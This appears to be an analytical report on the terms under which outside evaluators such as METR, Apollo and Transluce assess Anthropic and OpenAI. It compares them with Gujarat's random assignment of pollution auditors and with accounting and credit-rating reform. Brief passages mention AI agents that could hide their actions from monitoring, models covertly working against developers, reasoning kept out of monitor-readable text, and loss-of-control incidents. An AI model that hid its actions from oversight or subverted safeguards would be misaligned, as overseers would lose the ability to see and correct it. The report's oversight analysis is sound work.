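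Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter that month: control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. OpenAI also published a position, which agreed that assessors should control their findings. But it wanted the two sides to settle scope and access before any testing, and companies to be able to protect sensitive information.

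### The dispute over publication

In private, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position in talks with some evaluators, according to one person.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

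Neither reply contradicts the Reuters account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and both companies described their current positions, not their earlier requests. OpenAI had also departed from its stated practice that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions.

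The exercise also shows why evaluators want inside access. The two researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some of its technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

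To keep evaluators from carrying secrets to a rival, the two sides discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Either measure could weaken the evaluation. Staff may be less frank with an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and the ban would divide a profession of only a few hundred people among competing companies.

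Evaluators can also lose secrets by accident. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. Company-owned devices that stay on the premises, which OpenAI required in the summer exercise, reduce this risk without restricting what an evaluator can conclude.

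### What Anthropic agreed with METR

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. This goes far beyond the single staff interview included in the most open engagements that Brundage and colleagues knew of in January.

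The agreement makes exceptions for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural network). Reuters reported that this information would remain off limits to METR, but a shorter item from CNA and a report from UA.News describe it as information that Anthropic may redact from METR's reports. METR's conclusions can still take the information into account if METR can see it but not publish it, whereas if METR cannot see it at all, its conclusions may be wrong in ways it cannot detect.

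There are good reasons to protect all three, but protecting any of them could hide something important. Customers expect privacy, but their conversations with a model may include some of its worst misuse. A company can ask its lawyers to investigate an incident, which may make much of the investigation privileged. Architecture is a valuable trade secret, but it can affect safety, because some designs could let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in text that a monitor can read. METR could look for signs of this in the model's behaviour, but seeing the design would be a more direct check.

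Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute them in public as long as it does not reveal the missing text. This puts some pressure on Anthropic, because a public objection would embarrass the company, but readers would still have to decide whom to believe without seeing the evidence.

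Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment, so it meets the financial criterion, but it relies on free use of the companies' models, so its operational independence is less clear.

### Evaluators with fewer rights

METR's terms are the most generous of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

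| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can dispute | None announced |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the virology test, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR lacks the expertise to review this subject, so the public depends on SecureBio here, but Anthropic can stop SecureBio from publishing.

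Anthropic has a better case for secrecy in biology than in most fields, since a detailed account of a weakness could help somebody make a weapon. Redactions would deal with that danger, but a right of approval also gives Anthropic control over the conclusions. Anthropic also already knew SecureBio, which had published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic has said that after the current review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish, so SecureBio has something to gain from pleasing the company whose work it is judging.

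Anthropic announced in September that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. The planned work included model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended, but the two companies had not settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. In October Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

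Accenture also has a large commercial agreement with Anthropic. A harsh report by Faculty could therefore put at risk business worth more to Accenture than the evaluation. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Trust in Faculty's reports depends partly on the terms of Accenture's agreement. To apply Anthropic's independence test, an outsider would need to know how much Accenture earns from the agreement, how easily Anthropic could end it, and whether the people responsible for that income have authority over Faculty's evaluators.

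### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The two are alike in that someone who works inside a company for months learns which records exist and which staff know about them, and can notice when practice differs from written procedure.

But bank examiners work for the regulator. The bank cannot choose them or send them away, the law entitles them to see its records, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR and designed the tiers. No law requires it to keep METR in the building, and METR cannot order it to do anything.

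METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' findings normally stay confidential between the regulator and the bank. METR needs to publish because publicity is its only means of putting pressure on a company. A redaction therefore does more harm to METR's work than to a bank examiner's, because the regulator sees the examiner's whole report and can act on it.

Anthropic has proposed that the law require at least one evaluator without financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder. Until such a system exists, Anthropic continues to choose its own evaluators.

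Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic for another reason. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, while six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Krell wrote in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the announcement the best news of the week and hoped other developers would copy it.

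Krell is right that six people cannot read everything, and the AI readers' errors in the Hugging Face investigation suggest that AI can only partly make up for the team's small size. But six people who choose their own questions and follow them through a company's records can still find specific failures. Two researchers found several in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. A small team is much less able to show that a company has no serious failures.

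### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor how AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual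 property, which he denied.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that but did not explain how.

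Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from these statements. The researchers' accounts are specific about what OpenAI told them but can't show what its investigation found. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing its evidence. Both sides agree that contact with an outside safety organisation was part of the matter, but they disagree about whether the contact broke the rules and whether it was the true reason.

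Evaluators need staff to tell them where to look. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an employee who does not know why three colleagues lost their jobs may decide that it is safer to say nothing, as Wang predicted. In a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the three dismissed employees asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. They also urged it to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for backing out. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

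### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company was already under public pressure. California had also just sued it, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House accord.

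Where Anthropic gave one team broad access, OpenAI gave four organisations separate tasks.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models work covertly against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff whom assessors may speak to, and may withhold information |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not yet agreed |
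| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| Goodfire | Study models' internal workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research has made the largest announced commitment of time. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six from Apollo working inside OpenAI for four months, or about 24 person-months. The three Hugging Face investigators had six days on site, at most 18 person-days. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

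OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's two reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

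This rule protects the company from rumours and mistaken recollections, but it also makes it harder for Apollo to report things that only employees know, such as pressure from a manager that left no written record. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees therefore cannot use this route to raise a concern without the company knowing. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

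Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its pilot in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI approves each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

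Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, even though it will have access to at least one. If it found that such a model had the same tendencies as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, the public would not learn of it from the report. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can also bring it disputes over access or redactions. The committee is separate from OpenAI's management but is part of the foundation's board, so its review does not replace that of an outside reader.

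METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is examining, sample versions of the model from different points in training, and read the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. Goodfire's role is closer to a consultant's. It will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

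### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Critics focused on how far these terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Balesni recalled that in the week he left, evaluators were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already committed publicly.

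OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims. Both points have some merit. OpenAI is sharing source code, training data and unreleased models with outsiders. It also plans a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions.

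Still, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR had written in October that employee-level access would ideally include the codebase and infrastructure available to an employee studying similar questions, including training code. OpenAI's terms give most of its assessors much less than that, so they do not fulfil Altman's promise. They fit better with the accord, which calls only for some kind of independent evaluation.

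Splitting the work among specialists helps because each team knows its subject, and because OpenAI would find it harder to win the goodwill of several organisations than of one. But thezvi noticed that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which the Hugging Face investigation had also left out. METR's terms at Anthropic do cover that company's practices.

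### What the embedded teams have published

As of 5 December, METR's website had not featured any report from its embedded team at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish wrote that the work behind METR's November report on Anthropic's acceleration "began well before and is separate from" the embedded programme. That work also had different terms, which let Anthropic redact much more than customer data, privileged information and model architecture.

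If Anthropic keeps to the narrow redactions it announced in October, METR's first embedded report should include much more of its evidence. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and outside readers could not compare them. At OpenAI, Transluce's pilot runs into January 2027, and Apollo's four months will end in March at the earliest.

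## The Gujarat experiment: pollution auditors assigned at random

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the evaluators who now work inside their offices. Nobody has tested how evaluators' findings would change if AI developers lost that choice, but economists have run such a test on factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some industrial plants kept hiring their own pollution auditors, while others had to accept auditors the researchers assigned at random. A second team then measured the same pollution again to check how often each group of auditors had misreported it.

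### When plants hired their own auditors

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop industrial waste from flowing into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie funds policy evaluations and helped pay for the experiment.) In response, the state's High Court required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants hired and paid private audit firms, whose auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons to sample smoke and waste water. Most of the plants in the later experiment were textile factories.

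The scheme had safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Plant owners also had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

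The price of an audit suggested that the safeguards were not working. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and some people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required samples. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator was not following up on them.

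The readings were stronger evidence. The legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in a boiler's smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working for the plants reported 73% of readings at 75% to 100% of this limit, and only 7% above it. When the second team measured the same plants, it found 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

The second team's readings would also have clustered just below the limit if plants were cleaning up only as much as they had to, or if the regulator had set the limit to suit them. Advance notice could account for some of the difference, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, whereas the second team arrived unannounced. But this does not easily explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell in such a narrow band. The auditors also reported too few very clean plants, probably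 because writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a measurement.

A pass on particulates was therefore almost no evidence that a plant was within the limit. Out of 100 plants, about 59 were over the limit and 93 passed. Even if all seven that failed were over the limit, so were 52 of the 93 that passed. A pass lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the law from 59% to 56% at best.

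### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random from firms that had volunteered, and the plant had to use that auditor. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee was nearly double the usual price but was meant to cover the cost of the work and leave only a modest profit.

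Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. These back-checks covered the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not when one would happen. The colleges had long experience taking such samples and did not audit plants of this class themselves.

In the second year the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. For each pollutant, they divided the difference between the auditor's reading and the back-check by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely the back-check readings varied. They averaged the results into one score per auditor. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

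Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. The auditors there had no warning and the results did not affect their pay, so the researchers could compare the two systems directly.

### How the auditors' reports changed

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
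| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Auditors' average reading compared with the back-check | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.09 too low |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The excess disappeared for air pollutants, but about 11 percentage points of it remained for water pollutants. Some auditors evidently kept inventing figures, since they put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 14%.

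More honest audit firms might have been more likely to volunteer for the new system, which would have improved the results without changing anyone's behaviour. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new system. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the choice of firms does not explain the result. When the researchers compared these same firms' readings with the back-checks, the improvement was about as large as the overall one, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

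The most useful finding for judging an auditor's independence is that the same audit companies, with the same certificates and equipment, reported different results when their income no longer depended on the plant.

### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment with the regulator, reports a 28% reduction in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

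The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers thought the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution but not enough to comply, and plants slightly over the limit did little. This is probably because accurate reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to penalize them. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

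Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 per plant in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions and leave out some of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Which of the reforms mattered

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plant. The new system combined random assignment, a higher fixed fee and back-checks for every plant, and the sample was too small to test each separately.

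The researchers also doubted that the parts of the reform would work alone. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, even if the fee came from a central pool. Back-checks would do little if auditors could still win business through a reputation for leniency. An unsupervised auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money, or pass it back to the plant, and report whatever the plant wanted. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

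Two parts of the reform have some weaker evidence of their own. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling through the previous year, but it rose by 0.26 standard deviations when they began to be paid for accuracy. All these auditors moved to the new pay at once, so something else that changed at the same time might explain the rise. Under the old system, auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check reported more accurately afterwards, presumably because they now expected others. Both results suggest that checking an auditor's accuracy matters in its own right, so a reform that changed only who chose and paid the auditor might achieve much less than the full package.

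Random assignment also did not get more plants to file audits. Under both systems, roughly 30% of plants filed none in a given year, despite the threat of closure. The researchers suspected that especially dirty plants were avoiding audits under the old system.

### What happened after the experiment

The regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the scheme had begun with a court order, so the reforms had to wait for the High Court to agree. Gujarat adopted them in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state. The pool of research money is gone and plants pay a fixed fee, but they still can't choose their auditor or bargain over the price.

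According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also required somebody to double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie found in 2019, four years after the reform, that the regulator had still not begun the on-site back-checks that had revealed the false readings in the experiment. Officials were reading through the reports instead. A former official said the regulator had adopted only the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later.

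India's national auditor, the CAG, later examined 26 audit reports from the reformed scheme, covering 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the air readings in the audit reports and those from government inspections and the plants' own automatic monitors. Only six of the audit reports assessed the plant's total emissions, and the calculation was wrong in five of those. The regulator had not raised the missing figures with the auditors. These findings show that random assignment had not ensured careful work. They do not show that auditors had returned to false reporting, because the CAG did not state whether the mismatches favoured the plants, and its sample included refineries and power stations, unlike the small and medium-sized plants in the experiment.

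The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the scheme but did not adopt them. In August 2025 the national government issued rules that provide for random assignment and bar auditors with financial ties to a plant (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules also let auditors accept work assigned by a company, and leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) pointed out that the rules do not address conflicts of interest arising from how auditors are paid.

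### Choosing the auditor at random, but not the target

While the audit experiment was under way, the same economists ran another on the regulator's own inspections, doubling the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

Inspectors had found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the regulator's usual ones. When they chose which plants to visit, they might inspect one they suspected ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. The economists' model implied that the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

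The two experiments are compatible. Assigning auditors at random stops a company from choosing a lenient one, but an examiner with good information should still decide where to look. Likewise, an AI auditor with limited time would do better to follow up suspicious records than to spread its effort evenly. A smaller random sample of records would still help find problems the auditor hadn't suspected.

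### What carries over to AI developers

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could repeat a physical pollution reading cheaply and within days. Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. A second team could rerun a test on the same model, and the conditions would be easier to repeat than at a factory, where emissions vary from day to day. The developer would have to preserve the exact version of the model and the original settings. A second team could also check a random sample of the records behind an audit, as METR and Redwood did when they traced 100 random messages in the Hugging Face investigation and found how much was missing.

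A judgement about a whole company cannot be checked against such a reading. Suppose one auditor concludes that a developer's models pose a very low risk and a second disagrees. The first may have been lenient, or the two may have weighed the same uncertain evidence differently. Paying auditors to agree with each other would not solve this, because it would reward them for guessing the majority view. Back-checks could still show whether the facts behind the judgement were right.

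Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and any of them could take the same samples. AI evaluators are few and specialised. If METR were drawn to review a chapter on biological weapons, the reviewers would be independent but lack the necessary expertise, and in some subjects only one or two organisations may be qualified. Evaluators also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have to invest in understanding a client, as they do in financial auditing.

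The fixed fee is easier to apply to AI, since any auditor needs enough money and time to do the work. A pooled fund could pay AI assessors without giving developers control of the money. But METR already refuses payment from developers and still depends on them for access. In Gujarat, a plant had to use the auditor it was assigned, and the report went to a regulator that could close the plant. No AI developer has to accept an auditor on those terms.

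## Accountants and credit-rating agencies, paid by those they judge

Large companies hire and pay the auditors who judge their accounts, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors. Since the 1930s, American law has required companies with publicly traded shares to have an outside auditor, who examines their books and gives an opinion on whether their financial statements follow accepted accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on this opinion. Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, now also earn most of their income from the borrowers.

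### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Houston energy company, kept debts off its books through a network of specially created companies. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, approved Enron's accounts. In late 2001 Enron cut its reported past profits by $650 million, according to *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006). Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

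Andersen was Enron's consultant as well as its auditor. In 2000 it earned about $52 million from Enron, slightly more than half of it for non-audit services. This was normal at the time. By 1999 the major accounting firms got 66% of their revenue from such services. Staff also moved between Andersen and Enron. Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

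The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had tried to restrict auditors' consulting work in 2000. The accounting firms lobbied against the plan, and 46 members of Congress wrote or called to question it. David Duncan, who led Andersen's audit of Enron, wrote a letter defending Andersen's double role, and Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent it to the SEC. The SEC settled for requiring companies to disclose how much they pay their auditors for each kind of work.

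Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as the scandal broke, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Its clients left, and it gave up its accounting licences that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but the firm had already collapsed. Andersen had also failed in its audits of Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and WorldCom, which later cut its reported profits by $9 billion.

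### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

In 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which moved the hiring of auditors from a company's managers to an audit committee of independent directors. The committee is still part of the company's board, and the company still pays the auditors.

The Act also bars auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. Moore and colleagues point out that the ban leaves out tax services and that regulators can grant exemptions case by case. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over to another partner after five years, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely.

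The largest change was a new regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Compulsory fees from public companies and brokers fund the board, so an audit firm can't cut the board's income. But the SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

### Whether rotation and inspection improved audits

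Rotating partners seems to have made little difference to audit quality. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the PCAOB's own data from 2008 to 2014. It covered 3,300 clients of the six largest firms and 2,385 compulsory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, they found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them. Kuang, Sherwood, Li and a co-author, using public data, also found no improvement in the first year or two after a change, according to Accounting Today's *Studies question need for auditor rotation*. Research in other countries has had mixed results.

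None of this is evidence against changing the audit firm, which the Act does not require. A new partner at the same firm has the same reason as the old one to keep the client. Moore and colleagues propose replacing the firm after a fixed term of perhaps five years and barring the client from dismissing it sooner. They acknowledge that the evidence on rotating firms is mixed too.

The evidence for inspections is better. Some governments do not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even those whose clients sell shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares these auditors with foreign auditors the board can inspect, and reports that the auditors open to inspection do better audits. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so inspection may not explain all of the gap. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and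 Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) also studied auditors outside the United States. Inspections improved their clients' accrual quality, a measure of how well reported profits match the cash a company eventually receives and pays out. Shroff found no evidence that this improvement in itself changed how the companies invested.

Investors seem to trust earnings figures more because of the inspections. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news once public oversight began. This can't show that the figures had become more accurate.

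The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and must publish a report on each inspection. The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. Such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte. The board selects audits for inspection largely based on risk, so the rates are not representative of all audits. The figures below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

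| Audit firm | Deficient audits, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, is sceptical. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he notes that the four largest firms' combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year, when the earlier trend suggested a rate between 14% and 17%. He puts the odds of a fall that large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000.

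Firms can challenge draft findings in private before the PCAOB publishes them. After the 2025 inspections, but before the reports were published, the SEC replaced most of the board. The new chair had spent forty years at EY, according to the SEC (2026), and EY's rate fell furthest among the four largest firms. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits this is speculation. The inspectors may also have picked different kinds of audits, which could explain part of the fall. The law keeps the draft reports secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the auditors improved or their regulator became more lenient.

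The law also keeps the board's criticisms of a firm's quality control secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG. The chair wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control, according to Vien in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* that the board proposed in June 2026 to drop a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems. The SEC approved amendments to the quality control standard on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December, according to Bramwell's *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'* (2026). In Gujarat, researchers caught false reports by repeating individual measurements. Inspectors who open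 fewer files will have fewer chances to catch an auditor who follows good procedures only on paper.

### How borrowers came to pay for their ratings

Investors used to pay for credit ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. The agencies had trouble stopping subscribers from sharing the ratings with people who had not paid. In 1970, Moody's began charging issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds. Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same for corporate bonds in July 1974.

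Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave to the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Anything that made bonds safer in general should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it would not explain why S&P caught up.

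S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, according to Jiang and colleagues' 2011 summary of the work. This rise cut the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. S&P raised ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

A more favourable explanation is that issuers tell an agency more when they have a contract with it. If they shared good news that investors did not know, some of the higher ratings were deserved. Evidence supports this explanation too, since agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after the switch. Both explanations can be true, because a client may give its examiner better information and also get gentler treatment. AI developers offer evaluators a similar bargain when they provide deep access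 on their own terms.

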